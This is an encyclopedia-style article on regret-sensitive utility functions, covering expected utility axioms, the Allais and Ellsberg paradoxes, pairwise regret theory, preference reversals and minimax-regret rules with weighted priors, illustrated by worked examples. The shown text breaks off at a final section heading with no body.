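# Regret-sensitive utility functions: choice under uncertainty, commitment and agent objectives

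## Expected utility, two puzzling choice patterns and the idea of regret

In decision theory, a regret-sensitive utility function values an outcome partly by comparing it with what the agent would have got by choosing differently. An ordinary utility function gives "winning nothing" a single value, but a regret-sensitive one can give it a lower value when the agent turned down a guaranteed million than when every option would have paid nothing.

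Interest in regret-sensitive utility functions grew out of problems with expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty. In 1953 and again in 1961, critics published simple choice problems in which many thoughtful people choose in ways the theory rules out. Regret seems a natural explanation. In 1982 David Bell and, separately, Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden formalised it as pairwise regret theory, which builds regret into utility. A different tradition treats regret as a safeguard for agents who do not know the probabilities. Such an agent works out the highest expected regret each option could have under any of the probabilities it takes seriously, then picks the option for which that figure is lowest. Opponents of both approaches hold that outcomes an agent has passed up should not count at all.

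### Expected utility and its axioms

Expected utility theory describes a decision in terms of states, options and outcomes. A state is one way the world might be, in the respects that matter to the choice. An option (many writers say "act") assigns an outcome to each state. The agent has a probability for each state and a utility function u, which gives higher numbers to outcomes the agent likes better. A probability assignment held before new information arrives is called a prior, and in the standard theory the agent has exactly one.

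The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) uses the example of a cook who must decide whether to crack one more egg into an omelette without knowing if the egg is fresh. Suppose the cook puts the probability of a fresh egg at 0.65 and has these (made-up) utilities:

| | Egg fresh (0.65) | Egg rotten (0.35) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crack it in | large omelette: 10 | ruined omelette: 0 | 6.5 |
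| Leave it out | small omelette: 6 | small omelette: 6 | 6 |

The last column comes from weighting each utility by the probability of its state and adding up:

EU(f) = Σ p(s) · u(f(s)), summed over all states s.

A rational agent, on this theory, picks the option with the highest expected utility, so the cook cracks the egg.

An older defence of maximising expected utility was that it leads to better results in the long run. A more durable defence relies on axioms. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern (in 1944, for known probabilities) and Leonard Savage (in 1954, for the agent's own degrees of belief) proved that an agent whose preferences satisfy a short list of conditions ranks options exactly as if it were maximising expected utility for some utility function. Anyone who rejects the theory therefore has to reject at least one of the conditions. One is transitivity, which requires that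 an agent that prefers x to y and y to z also prefers x to z. The two puzzles below concern a different condition, which comes in two versions.

The version for known probabilities is the independence axiom. Suppose an agent prefers lottery A to lottery B. Now change both lotteries in the same way, so that with some probability less than one the agent receives a third prize instead of playing the lottery. Under the axiom, the agent still prefers the changed A to the changed B, whatever the third prize and its probability are.

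The sure-thing principle is the counterpart for states. If two options have the same outcome in certain states, what that outcome is should not affect the choice between them. Savage (2012), in *The sure-thing principle*, a reprinted passage from the 1950s, motivates the idea with a businessman considering buying a property just before a presidential election. He would buy if he knew the Republican would win, and he would also buy if he knew the Democrat would. It is hard to dispute that he should therefore buy now, without knowing who will win.

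### The Allais choices

The French economist Maurice Allais found a way to quarrel. His 1953 example asks for two separate choices. The first is between

- A: $1 million for certain, and
- B: $5 million with probability 10%, $1 million with probability 89%, nothing with probability 1%.

The second is between

- C: $1 million with probability 11%, otherwise nothing, and
- D: $5 million with probability 10%, otherwise nothing.

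Most people, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, take A in the first choice and D in the second. No utility function fits that pair. Writing the prizes in millions:

- A over B means u(1) > 0.10u(5) + 0.89u(1) + 0.01u(0), so 0.11u(1) > 0.10u(5) + 0.01u(0).
- D over C means 0.10u(5) + 0.90u(0) > 0.11u(1) + 0.89u(0), so 0.10u(5) + 0.01u(0) > 0.11u(1).

The second line contradicts the first, however much or little the agent cares about the extra four million.

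Assigning the payoffs of all four options to the same hundred numbered tickets shows which axiom is violated. Ticket 1 pays a million under A and C and nothing under B and D. Tickets 2 to 11 pay one million under A and C and five million under B and D. On tickets 12 to 100, A and B both pay a million, and C and D both pay nothing. Under the sure-thing principle, those 89 tickets should not affect either choice. The other 11 present the same choice in both problems, so anyone who takes A should also take C. Savage himself was initially drawn to A and D, but changed his second choice to C after laying out the tickets in this way. Allais thought no change was needed. The two men had already clashed over the status of these axioms at a colloquium in Paris in 1952, which *Reconsiderations in the foundations of decision under uncertainty* (1987) revisits.

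One defence of choosing A and D is that the calculation leaves out regret. A person who takes B and ends up with nothing will know they passed up a certain million. If that outcome is correctly described as "$0 and regret", its utility is lower than that of plain $0, and the two lines above no longer contradict each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several philosophers and decision theorists who defend redescriptions of this kind. It also describes the standing worry that if anyone may redescribe outcomes at will, the axioms become trivial, because every choice satisfies them under some description. The appeal to regret therefore needs a definition that fixes in advance when there is regret and how much.

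### The Ellsberg choices

Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, went after a different part of the theory, the assumption that the agent has one definite probability for every state. Imagine an urn with 90 balls. Thirty are red. The other sixty are black or yellow, in a proportion the agent does not know. Someone will draw one ball at random, and there are four bets:

| Bet on | Red (30 balls) | Black (0 to 60) | Yellow (the rest of the 60) |
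|---|---|---|---|
| red | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| black | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| red or yellow | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| black or yellow | $0 | $100 | $100 |

The agent first chooses between the bets on red and on black, and then between the bets on red or yellow and on black or yellow. The usual answers are red, then black or yellow. Both times people go for the odds they know. The chance of red is exactly one third, while that of black could be anything from zero to two thirds; the chance of black or yellow is exactly two thirds, while that of red or yellow could be anything from one third to one. An agent with a single prior, and a preference for $100 over $0, cannot choose like this:

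- Red over black means p(red) > p(black).
- Black or yellow over red or yellow means p(black) + p(yellow) > p(red) + p(yellow), so p(black) > p(red).

Some people give the opposite answer both times, which contradicts expected utility in the same way, with the signs reversed. These choices again violate the sure-thing principle, because the two pairs of bets differ only in the yellow column, and within each pair the yellow column is constant.

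Ellsberg collected his answers informally, from colleagues among others, so they are poor evidence of how common the pattern is but better evidence that it survives reflection. When he asked people to reconsider their choices in light of the axioms, a number of them, whom he describes as both sophisticated and reasonable, decided not to change their answers. The economist Paul Samuelson obeyed the axioms. Jacob Marschak broke them "cheerfully, even with gusto", and Howard Raiffa broke them and felt guilty. Savage, who had argued himself out of the Allais choices, kept to the pattern that the axioms forbid, at least when Ellsberg last tested him.

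Ellsberg attributed his choice pattern to ambiguity, a quality of the agent's information that depends on its amount, type, reliability and consistency. In his summary, when ambiguity is high, many people seem to act as if the worst outcomes were somewhat more likely than their best estimates indicate. His explanation does not involve regret, and it is less obvious that regret can explain this pattern than that it can explain the Allais pattern.

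### What regret is

Halpern and Leung (2015), in *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems*, give the definition that most formal work starts from. Take a menu M, the set of options against which the agent judges its choice. In each state, find the highest utility that any option on the menu yields there. This is the benchmark, b(s). The regret of option f in state s is the benchmark minus the utility of the realised outcome, the one that f brings in that state:

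reg(f, s) = b(s) − u(f(s)), where b(s) is the largest u(g(s)) for any option g in M.

Regret is never negative, and it is zero for whichever option turns out to have been best. If the cook cracks a rotten egg, the realised utility is 0 and the benchmark is 6 (the small omelette), so regret is 6. If the cook leaves out a fresh egg, regret is 10 − 6 = 4. In the other two cases, regret is zero. Regret here is a quantity, so an agent can have a regret of 4 and feel nothing, perhaps because it never learns that the egg was fresh.

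The menu can include options that are no longer open. Halpern and Leung allow the agent to choose from one set and measure regret against another. They mention someone who compares today's job offers with the options they might have had if they had chosen a different career years ago.

Regret differs from disappointment, though people often use the words interchangeably. Regret comes from comparing the realised outcome with what another option would have brought in the same state, while disappointment comes from comparing it with what the same option would have brought in a better state. Someone who bets on red rather than black and sees a yellow ball drawn may be disappointed but has nothing to regret, since black would have lost too. The cook who leaves out a fresh egg feels regret but not disappointment, because the small omelette is exactly what that choice was expected to produce.

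Ellsberg pointed out that his choosers cannot be minimising their largest regret, because the regrets in his two pairs of bets are identical. In both pairs, the agent regrets choosing the bet that loses on red if the ball is red, and the bet that loses on black if it is black. The amounts of regret are the same in both pairs, and a yellow ball brings none. An agent that decides only by these regrets and what it knows about the urn must therefore treat the two pairs alike, however it weighs the regrets. Explaining the Ellsberg pattern by regret requires an additional element, such as a wider menu of options.

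The Allais pairs have the same feature if a single draw from the hundred tickets settles all the gambles. If ticket 1 is drawn, the person who took D misses out on a million, just as the person who took B does. Losing with D is easier to bear only if separate draws settle C and D, because then C would probably have lost as well. Pairwise regret theory relies on separate draws to explain the Allais choices.

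### Why proportional regret changes nothing

It is tempting to suppose that an agent that minimises expected regret must choose differently from one that maximises expected utility. It need not. Suppose that the agent has one prior p, that its choice does not affect the probabilities of the states, and that the menu is fixed. The expected regret of an option f is

Σ p(s) · [b(s) − u(f(s))] = Σ p(s) · b(s) − EU(f).

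The first term on the right is the expected benchmark. It does not contain f, so it is the same for every option, and the option with the smallest expected regret has the greatest expected utility. Halpern (2013), in *Weighted regret-based likelihood*, reports this as well known and adds the corollary that, with a single prior, the ranking by expected regret does not depend on the menu. A new option can raise the benchmark, but it does so by the same amount for every option being compared.

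The cook's expected benchmark is 0.65 × 10 + 0.35 × 6 = 8.6. The expected regret is 8.6 − 6.5 = 2.1 for cracking the egg and 8.6 − 6 = 2.6 for leaving it out. The two options differ by 0.5 in both expected utility and expected regret.

Combining the two aims does not help either. If an agent values each outcome at its utility minus k times its regret, for some positive k, then the expected value of an option f is (1 + k) · EU(f) minus k times the expected benchmark. This again ranks options exactly as EU does, however large k is, so even an agent that gives regret great weight chooses as if it felt none.

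Popular accounts sometimes miss this. HET Website's *Alternative Expected Utility* illustrates regret theory with the difference u(x) − u(y) between the chosen and the forgone outcome, and derives the difference between two expected utilities. It then presents minimising expected regret as a rival rule that allows preferences to run in circles. That formula rules out circles because it ranks options by their expected utilities, which are fixed numbers. The page does say that regret theorists are not committed to the simple difference, but preferences can run in circles only if they use a different formula.

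Regret can change what an agent chooses from a menu in three ways. One is through a nonlinear penalty. If the cook minimises the expected square of regret, cracking the egg scores 0.35 × 36 = 12.6 and leaving it out scores 0.65 × 16 = 10.4. The cook therefore leaves the egg out, although cracking it has the higher expected utility. Squaring makes the larger regret outweigh the smaller but more likely one. Pairwise regret theory also gives large differences more than proportional weight.

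The agent can also have several priors. Suppose the cook knows only that the probability of a fresh egg is between 0.5 and 0.9. The expected regret is at most 3 for cracking the egg (at probability 0.5) and at most 3.6 for leaving it out (at 0.9), so a cook who minimizes the worst-case expected regret cracks it. A cook who maximizes the worst-case expected utility leaves it out, because the worst case is 5 for cracking it and 6 for leaving it out. The benchmark no longer cancels, because the least favourable prior differs between the options and the expected benchmark depends on the prior.

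Finally, the benchmark can depend on the choice. Suppose the probability of a fresh egg is again 0.65, but the cook counts only regrets that will be discovered and throws away an unused egg unopened. Leaving the egg out then carries no regret, while cracking it still carries an expected regret of 2.1. Even a proportional penalty now makes the cook leave the egg out if k is greater than about 0.24.

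## The case for putting regret into the utility function

Pairwise regret theory, as proposed by Bell and by Loomes and Sugden, uses a single formula for how regret affects a choice between two options. Because the formula is the same for every choice, theorists cannot invoke regret only where it would save the theory. All three thought the theory describes how people choose. They also made the more controversial claim that people who choose this way may be perfectly reasonable.

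### Why regret might belong in utility

Analysts who compared real choices with expected utility theory usually described an outcome by the money the agent ended up with. When people failed to maximise the expected utility of money, the usual explanation was that consistency takes too much thought, so people rely on mental shortcuts. Bell's paper, *Regret in Decision Making under Uncertainty*, proposes that this description of outcomes may be incomplete because it leaves out regret. Suppose an investor turns down some shares and later learns that they have doubled in price. She has as much money as she would have if they had crashed, but she regrets her decision, and she could have foreseen that she would. If she accepts a slightly lower return to avoid that regret, she is giving up money for something she wants. Bell concludes that expected utility theory predicts choices better once it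 includes regret, and that it may also become a more convincing guide to what people should do.

Loomes and Sugden assume that people compare the outcome of their choice with what they would have got by choosing differently. They feel regret if the other option would have been better, and rejoicing, a kind of pleasure, if it would have been worse. Loomes and Sugden also assume that people foresee these feelings and allow for them when they choose, and they see nothing irrational in either the feelings or the foresight. Some of the resulting choices violate the standard axioms, which Loomes and Sugden take as a reason to doubt that those axioms are the only acceptable basis for rational choice. Expected utility theory takes an agent's tastes as given, so it provides no obvious ground for rejecting a distaste for regret.

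The second assumption has a good deal of support. In *Aversion to risk of regret and preference for positively skewed risks*, Gollier (2016) calls the psychological evidence that people change their choices because they anticipate regret "overwhelming", and cites applications in medicine, insurance, auctions and finance. As advice, however, Bell's argument gives a reason to avoid regret only to someone who will feel it, not to an agent for which regret is only a number.

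### The formula and the shape of Q

Let u(x) be the utility that outcome x would have if it had simply arrived, without any choice on the agent's part. Loomes and Sugden add a term for the comparison. If the agent gets x and would have got y from the other option, its utility is

m(x, y) = u(x) + R(u(x) − u(y)).

R is zero when the two outcomes are equally good, negative when the forgone outcome is better (regret), and positive when it is worse (rejoicing). Now take a state in which option A brings a and option B brings b, and write d for u(a) − u(b). An agent that chooses A gets m(a, b), and one that chooses B gets m(b, a). The net advantage of A in that state is the difference:

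Q(d) = m(a, b) − m(b, a) = d + R(d) − R(−d).

The agent chooses A over B if the net advantages, weighted by the probabilities of the states, add up to more than zero:

Σ p(s) · Q(u(A(s)) − u(B(s))) > 0.

An advantage for A is an equal disadvantage for B, so Q(−d) = −Q(d). If Q is a straight line, the rule reduces to comparing expected utilities, as in the earlier result about proportional regret. For a regret-averse agent, Q is convex when d is positive, which means it gets steeper as the gap between the two outcomes widens. One large gap therefore counts for more than two small gaps that add up to it. For example, the cook who minimises the expected square of regret, and so leaves the egg out, has Q(d) = d² for positive d.

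A convex Q can explain why the same person buys both lottery tickets and insurance. Suppose utility equals money and Q(d) = d² for positive d. A ticket costs $1 and has a one in a thousand chance of paying $1,000. Buying it leaves the agent $999 ahead with probability 0.001 and $1 behind otherwise. The agent buys because 0.001 × 999² ≈ 998 is greater than 0.999 × 1² = 0.999. Now suppose the agent faces a one in a thousand chance of losing $1,000, which it can insure against for $1. Insurance leaves it $999 ahead if the loss occurs and $1 behind otherwise. The numbers are the same, so the agent buys insurance too. An expected utility maximiser with the same u would be indifferent in both cases.

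*Regret theory, Allais' Paradox, and Savage's omelet* (Bardakhchyan and Allahverdyan, 2023) uses a bet at even odds to show that regret aversion differs from ordinary risk aversion. The agent chooses between a sure sum and an equal chance of getting slightly more or slightly less. Each of the two gaps has probability one half, so the one that is larger in utility determines the choice, however steeply Q rises. The agent prefers the sure sum if u is concave (each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before) and the bet if u is convex. In two-outcome bets of this kind, Q matters only when the larger gap is the less likely one.

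Peter Fishburn arrived at much the same mathematics with no interest in regret. He asked what remains of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory if an agent's preferences need not be transitive, and used weaker axioms to derive a function φ(x, y) that measures how strongly the agent prefers outcome x to outcome y. The function satisfies φ(y, x) = −φ(x, y), and the agent compares two lotteries by averaging φ over all pairs of prizes. Replacing φ(x, y) with Q(u(x) − u(y)) gives pairwise regret theory for independent lotteries. Someone who does not want to base the theory on feelings can therefore reach the formula through axioms, although the axioms do not explain why Q should be convex.

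### The Allais choices, worked through

As an illustration, suppose that for the Allais options u($0) = 0, u($1 million) = 1 and u($5 million) = 1.5, and that Q(d) = d⁴ for positive d. An expected utility maximiser with the same u chooses B and D, because 0.10 × 1.5 is more than 0.11 × 1.

In the first choice, A pays a certain million. B is ahead by 0.5 when it pays five million (probability 0.10) and behind by 1 when it pays nothing (probability 0.01). With probability 0.89 they pay the same, so the gap is zero.

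- For B: 0.10 × Q(0.5) = 0.10 × 0.0625 = 0.00625.
- For A: 0.01 × Q(1) = 0.01.

The agent takes the sure million, even though B has the higher expected utility (1.04 against 1). It gives up 0.04 to avoid a one per cent chance of losing a million it could have had, which is the trade Bell had in mind.

The second choice is between C, an 11% chance of a million, and D, a 10% chance of five million. If separate draws settle them, there are four cases:

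| Case | Probability | Option ahead | Gap in utility | Q of the gap | Probability × Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| both win | 0.11 × 0.10 = 0.011 | D | 0.5 | 0.0625 | 0.0007 |
| only D wins | 0.89 × 0.10 = 0.089 | D | 1.5 | 5.0625 | 0.4506 |
| only C wins | 0.11 × 0.90 = 0.099 | C | 1 | 1 | 0.099 |
| both lose | 0.89 × 0.90 = 0.801 | neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

D scores about 0.451 and C scores 0.099, so the agent takes D. With the same u and Q for both choices, the agent has chosen A and then D, which is the Allais pattern.

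Nearly all of D's score comes from the second row, where D pays five million and C would have paid nothing, a utility gap of 1.5. A gap that large cannot arise in the first choice, because anyone who turns down B gets a million. It is three times the gap between one million and five million, so it counts 81 times as much when the gaps are raised to the fourth power.

### When the pattern should disappear

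Now suppose a single draw from the hundred numbered tickets decides both C and D. C is ahead by 1 on ticket 1, D is ahead by 0.5 on tickets 2 to 11, and the other 89 tickets make no difference. The agent compares 0.01 × Q(1) = 0.01 with 0.10 × Q(0.5) = 0.00625. This is the same comparison as in the first choice, and the agent takes C. The Allais pattern disappears, although each gamble still offers the same prizes with the same probabilities.

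For any u and any Q, a state in which both options have the same outcome contributes Q(0) = 0, whatever that outcome is, so pairwise regret theory satisfies the sure-thing principle. The theory does break the independence axiom, which concerns lotteries described only by their prizes and probabilities. It can also break transitivity.

In expected utility theory and most of its rivals, each gamble's value depends only on its own prizes and their probabilities, so whether two gambles share a draw cannot affect the choice between them. In pairwise regret theory, it can reverse the choice, and experimenters have used this difference to test the theory. A weakness of the theory's explanation of the Allais paradox is that it has to assume people picture separate draws, since Allais did not say how the draws were related.

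Bardakhchyan and Allahverdyan worked out what the explanation demands of u and Q when the draws are separate. First, the agent must take the sure million, which requires

Q(u(1) − u(0)) > 10 · Q(u(5) − u(1)), with prizes in millions.

The move from nothing to one million must therefore matter far more than the move from one million to five. In the worked example the two sides are 1 and 0.625. Second, Q must be superadditive over these gaps, so that the whole counts for more than the sum of its parts:

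Q(u(5) − u(0)) > Q(u(1) − u(0)) + Q(u(5) − u(1)).

In the example, the values are 5.0625 and 1.0625, so the first exceeds the second by 4. Every strictly convex Q with Q(0) = 0 satisfies this condition, and so do some functions that are not convex everywhere.

Bardakhchyan and Allahverdyan present the two conditions as sufficient together, but they are slightly too weak, because the surplus also has to be large enough. With shared tickets, D trails C by 0.01 × Q(1) − 0.10 × Q(0.5) = 0.00375. Separate draws shift the comparison toward D by 0.089 times the surplus, which comes to 0.356 here and easily covers the shortfall. But if an agent's Q is almost a straight line and it values a million nearly as much as five million, it meets both conditions with a tiny surplus. That agent chooses A and C whether or not the gambles share a draw.

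The size of the prizes also matters. Bardakhchyan and Allahverdyan try a logarithmic utility, u(x) = ln(x/γ + 1), where they interpret γ roughly as the agent's initial wealth. For Q they use a hyperbolic sine, sinh(d/β), which prevents cycles in preferences over independent lotteries. With β = 1, an agent whose γ is below about $21,000 takes the sure million and then D, while an agent above that threshold takes B and D, as expected utility theory allows. Only the ratio of γ to the prizes matters, so shrinking the prizes has the same effect as making the agent richer. This fits reports that the Allais pattern often fails to appear when the stakes are small. The threshold depends on β, and other values put it anywhere from about ten cents to about $333,000, so the $21,000 figure is not an empirical estimate.

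They also mention that people choose more consistently when they see the gambles in matching columns, and infer that those people were not following regret theory. This assumes that people who see the columns still imagine a separate draw for each gamble. But someone who takes each column to be a shared set of tickets should choose consistently under pairwise regret theory.

### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

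The theory's other early success was explaining a puzzle that psychologists had found. When people are offered a bet that will probably pay a modest sum and a long shot at a bigger one, many choose the likely bet but price the long shot higher. Economists found this hard to believe, and David Grether and Charles Plott ran experiments designed to discredit the psychologists' work as it applied to economics. The reversals persisted in those experiments, which they reported in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979).

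In *A Rationale for Preference Reversal*, Loomes and Sugden (1983) argued that regret could lead people to choose one bet but put a higher price on the other. People choosing between two bets compare them with each other, but people pricing a bet compare it with a sure sum of money, looking for the sum that is just as good. In pairwise regret theory, the regret from a bet depends on the alternative, so the two tasks can rank the bets differently.

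Suppose, for example, that utility equals money and Q(d) = d² for positive d. The likely bet pays $10 with probability 0.9, the long shot pays $27 with probability 0.2, and the two outcomes are independent.

- *Price of the likely bet: $7.50.* Against a sure $7.50, the bet is $2.50 ahead with probability 0.9 and $7.50 behind with probability 0.1. Both sides score 5.625.
- *Price of the long shot: $9.* Against a sure $9, it is $18 ahead with probability 0.2 and $9 behind with probability 0.8. Both sides score 64.8.
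- *Direct choice: the likely bet.* It is $10 ahead when it alone wins, which scores 0.72 × 100 = 72. The long shot is $17 ahead when both win and $27 ahead when it alone wins, which scores 0.18 × 289 + 0.02 × 729 = 66.6.

The long shot pays only $5.40 on average, but the agent values it at $9 because taking $9 instead risks the regret of missing out on another $18. That regret is usually smaller when the alternative is the likely bet, which will probably have paid $10 as well, and rejecting the likely bet carries a large chance of regret of its own. The agent has made no mistake in setting its prices, but its preferences are circular: it prefers a sure $8 to the likely bet, the long shot to the $8, and the likely bet to the long shot.

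The psychologists explained the reversals by saying that pricing and choosing involve different mental processes. Someone who has to answer in dollars pays more attention to the dollars the bet offers, and so overprices bets with large prizes. The mispricing and regret explanations predict different results when people choose between each bet and a fixed sum, such as $8, instead of naming a price. If mispricing alone causes the reversals, they should vanish, but if regret is at work, the circular choices should remain. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (1989), in *Preference Reversal*, tested this experimentally and reproduced the reversals with choices alone.

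A year later, Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990) concluded in *The causes of preference reversal* that failures of transitivity cannot adequately account for the reversals. They attributed most of the effect to people overpricing long shots, and counted the result against regret theory. The two findings are compatible, because Loomes and colleagues showed that circular choices occur and can take the form of a reversal, whereas Tversky and colleagues asked what mainly causes the reversals people show when they name prices. If overpricing causes most of those reversals, regret explains fewer of them than Loomes and Sugden hoped in 1983.

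### Menus of more than two options

The formula compares two options at a time, but most menus have more than two. If an agent's pairwise preferences are cyclic, no option may beat all the others, and the agent needs a further rule. In *Some implications of a more general form of regret theory* (1987), Loomes and Sugden proposed a generalised version for larger menus and compared it with Fishburn's extension.

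Later economists have mostly used a simpler method, which Gollier credits to John Quiggin. In 1994 Quiggin added the assumption that an option should not affect the choice if another option on the menu is at least as good in every state. Each outcome is then compared only with the best one available in that state, which serves as the benchmark. Utility becomes a function U(x, y) of the realised outcome x and the benchmark y, and the agent picks the option with the highest expected U. The agent no longer feels any rejoicing, since no outcome on the menu can beat the benchmark. With only two options and the same additive form as before, U(x, y) = u(x) + R(u(x) − u(y)), this is pairwise regret theory without the rejoicing term. Each option on a given menu has a single expected utility, so preferences within the menu cannot form a cycle, although they may change when the menu does.

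Gollier distinguishes two attitudes that writers on regret had often treated as one. An agent dislikes regret if U falls as y rises, so it would rather not have tempting alternatives on the menu. But if a higher benchmark lowers the utility of every realised outcome by the same amount, this dislike does not affect what the agent picks from a given menu, for the same reason that the proportional penalty did not. Choice within a menu depends on how x and y interact. Gollier calls an agent regret-risk-averse if an extra dollar is worth more to it when the benchmark is higher. This means that the cross-derivative U_xy is positive, a property called supermodularity.

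Gollier illustrates this with an urn that holds a hundred balls, numbered 0 to 99. The agent holds a lottery that pays the number on the ball, in dollars. On the first menu, the alternative pays $100 if ball 0 comes up and nothing otherwise, so the agent has a regret of 100 with probability 0.01 and no regret otherwise. The second menu has two alternatives. One pays a dollar more than the number on the ball for balls 0 to 49, the other does the same for balls 50 to 99, and each pays nothing elsewhere. The agent then has a regret of 1 whichever ball comes up. In both cases, the agent's lottery has the same payoff distribution, the benchmark takes each value from 1 to 100 with equal probability, and the expected regret is 1. The only difference is that the second menu tends to have high benchmarks where the agent's own payoff is high. A regret-risk-averse agent prefers the second menu. Gollier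 thinks most people would too, but grants that researchers have yet to test this properly. Savage's rule of minimising the largest possible regret is the limiting case, in which aversion to regret risk is infinite.

Aversion to regret risk makes an agent more willing to gamble. Suppose a ticket costs $1 and pays a million dollars with probability one in a million. Buying it almost certainly leads to a regret of $1, while declining it carries a one in a million chance of a regret of $999,999. Because the bet is fair, the expected regret is the same either way, just under a dollar, but declining concentrates it in one very unlikely case. Buying the ticket therefore makes the agent's regret less risky, even though it makes the payoff riskier. The reduction in regret risk is greater when the prize is larger and less likely, which may explain why racetrack bettors favour long shots. Gollier acknowledges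 that there are other possible explanations, since some ordinary utility functions also favour such bets.

This links regret to rank-dependent utility, one of the main alternatives to expected utility theory. In that model, an agent facing a gamble with two prizes replaces the probability p of the better one with a decision weight w(p). Experiments usually find that people give too much weight to small chances of winning and too little to near-certain ones, so a graph of w looks like a back-to-front S. Suppose, to simplify, that a dollar is worth twice as much to a regret-averse agent when the gamble wins, because the benchmark is then higher. The agent then compares the gamble with a sure sum as if the odds of winning were doubled. It treats a 10% chance as about 18%, which looks like the overweighting of small chances seen in experiments. But it also treats a 99% chance as about 99.5%,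 whereas people typically give such a chance less weight than its probability.

Gollier (2016), in *Explaining rank-dependent utility with regret and rejoicing*, proves that regret-risk aversion always produces weights at least as high as the true probabilities, so it cannot by itself explain why a sure thing is especially attractive. The regret-averse agent in the Allais calculation still took the sure million because the additive formula combines two attitudes. A regret penalty that grows more than proportionally makes the agent averse to regret risk and, for any fixed benchmark, to risk in its own payoff. This aversion to payoff risk pushes the agent towards the sure million and towards insurance. Gollier treats it separately, as part of ordinary risk aversion, and regards the additive formula as too specific.

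To recover the other half of the curve, Gollier brings back a form of rejoicing, which he calls elation. The agent now also compares its outcome with the worst one on the menu, and likes the risk in that comparison. This lowers the weights and makes near-certainties less attractive. With both attitudes, the model can reproduce almost exactly the curve that Tversky and Kahneman published in 1992. The close fit is less impressive because the model has a separate adjustable attitude for each end of the curve. A stronger test would vary the menu. In rank-dependent utility, an agent's weights stay the same whatever else is on offer. In Gollier's model they come from the comparison, so the same gamble can carry different weights beside different alternatives.

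## The case for minimising regret when probabilities are unknown

Pairwise regret theory changes the agent's utilities but still assumes a single prior. The second view of regret concerns agents that cannot justify a single prior and so cannot calculate one expected utility for each option. Such an agent instead limits its regret, which is how far it might fall short of the best it could have done.

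### A robot with no good prior

Halpern and Leung (2018), in *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret*, illustrate the problem with a bakery's delivery robot that falls down a flight of stairs while carrying 1,000 cupcakes. The fall broke one cupcake if the stairs were low and ten if they were high, and the robot does not know which. The client will accept one broken cupcake but not ten. The robot can carry on, go back for a new batch, or open the container and count. Counting costs 4,999 units of utility, but the robot can then make the right choice. Regrets are in brackets:

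| | One broken | Ten broken | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 10,000 (0) | −10,000 (10,000) | 10,000 |
| Go back | 0 (10,000) | 0 (0) | 10,000 |
| Check | 5,001 (4,999) | −4,999 (4,999) | 4,999 |

A robot that maximises expected utility should carry on if the probability of one broken cupcake is 0.51 and go back if it is 0.49. It should check only if the probability is between 0.4999 and 0.5001. A robot with no evidence about the stairs could assume the two cases are equally likely and check, but its decision would then depend on a probability it had made up. Halpern and Leung point out that having no idea which hypothesis is true is very different from believing that both are equally likely.

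A defender of expected utility can reply that the agent should still use its best estimate. Ellsberg imagines such a defender objecting that the estimate already includes the bad possibilities, so an agent that gives them extra weight counts them twice. The agent answers that it knows how little its estimate is based on. It would bet on the estimate for pennies, but when the stakes are high it also wants to know how much it could reasonably expect to lose. Ellsberg uses this argument to defend considering the worst expected payoff, but it applies equally well to the worst expected regret, because in both cases the agent wants an option that does tolerably well under every prior it takes seriously.

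### From Savage's rule to sets of priors

Savage proposed the simplest regret rule in 1951, a few years after the Swiss economist Jürg Niehans had put forward the same idea. Under minimax regret, the agent finds each option's largest regret in any state and picks the option for which this is smallest:

choose f to minimise max over s of reg(f, s).

The robot should therefore check, since it then misses out on at most 4,999. The rule needs no probabilities, but it also ignores any the agent has, so a state the agent considers almost impossible counts as much as any other.

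Minimax expected regret lets the agent use partial knowledge. The agent has a set P of priors, finds each option's expected regret under the prior least favourable to it, and picks the option for which that figure is smallest:

choose f to minimise max over p in P of Σ p(s) · reg(f, s).

Suppose the robot knows that the probability of one broken cupcake is between 0.2 and 0.4. Its expected regret is at most 8,000 if it carries on, at most 4,000 if it goes back, and 4,999 if it checks. It should now go back, because the information isn't worth the regret that checking causes.

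If P contains only one prior, the expected benchmark is the same for every act, so an agent following the rule maximises expected utility. If P contains every possible prior, the least favourable one puts all its probability on the state with the largest regret, which gives Savage's rule.

Minimax expected regret, like expected utility, can be derived from axioms. *Regret aversion and opportunity dependence* (Hayashi, 2008) axiomatises choice by an agent that anticipates regret but judges some states more likely than others, and obtains minimax regret with several priors as a special case. *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences* (Stoye, 2011) brings several such models into one framework. Such theorems do not show that rationality requires the axioms.

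### Giving the priors weights

A set of priors has a sharp boundary. An agent that allows any probability from 0.2 to 0.4 fully considers 0.4 but ignores 0.41. The agent may also be unable to learn. Suppose a passer-by tells the robot that the first 100 cupcakes are intact. This is evidence for the low stairs, but if the robot updates each prior separately, one remains certain that exactly one cupcake is broken and the other that ten are. Neither prior drops out, and the robot's decision stays the same, as it would even if the passer-by had vouched for the first 990.

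Halpern and Leung therefore give each prior a weight α(p) between 0 and 1, with at least one prior at 1. The agent multiplies each prior's expected regret by its weight before looking for the worst case:

choose f to minimise max over p in P of α(p) · Σ p(s) · reg(f, s).

When evidence arrives, the agent multiplies each weight by the probability of that evidence under the corresponding prior, then rescales the weights so that the largest is 1 again. The probability that the first 100 cupcakes are intact is 0.9 if one cupcake is broken and about 0.35 if ten are, so the hypothesis of ten broken cupcakes now has a weight of about 0.39. The largest weighted regret is about 3,900 for carrying on, 4,999 for checking and 10,000 for going back, so the robot carries on.

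The weights resemble probabilities over the priors, but the agent does not average with them. If two priors both have weight 1, the agent cannot rank them, which is different from considering them equally likely. When the evidence comes from a stable source, such as repeated tosses of the same coin, the weights concentrate on the priors closest to the truth and the agent comes to maximise expected utility. If each toss uses a different coin, updating the weights this way is inappropriate. Halpern and Leung also acknowledge that an agent following the rule may abandon a plan that was best at the start.

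Halpern and Leung's case for the weighted rule is mainly practical. They recommend it to agents who cannot describe their uncertainty with a single prior, and do not call an agent irrational for choosing differently.

### Why not just guard against the worst payoff?

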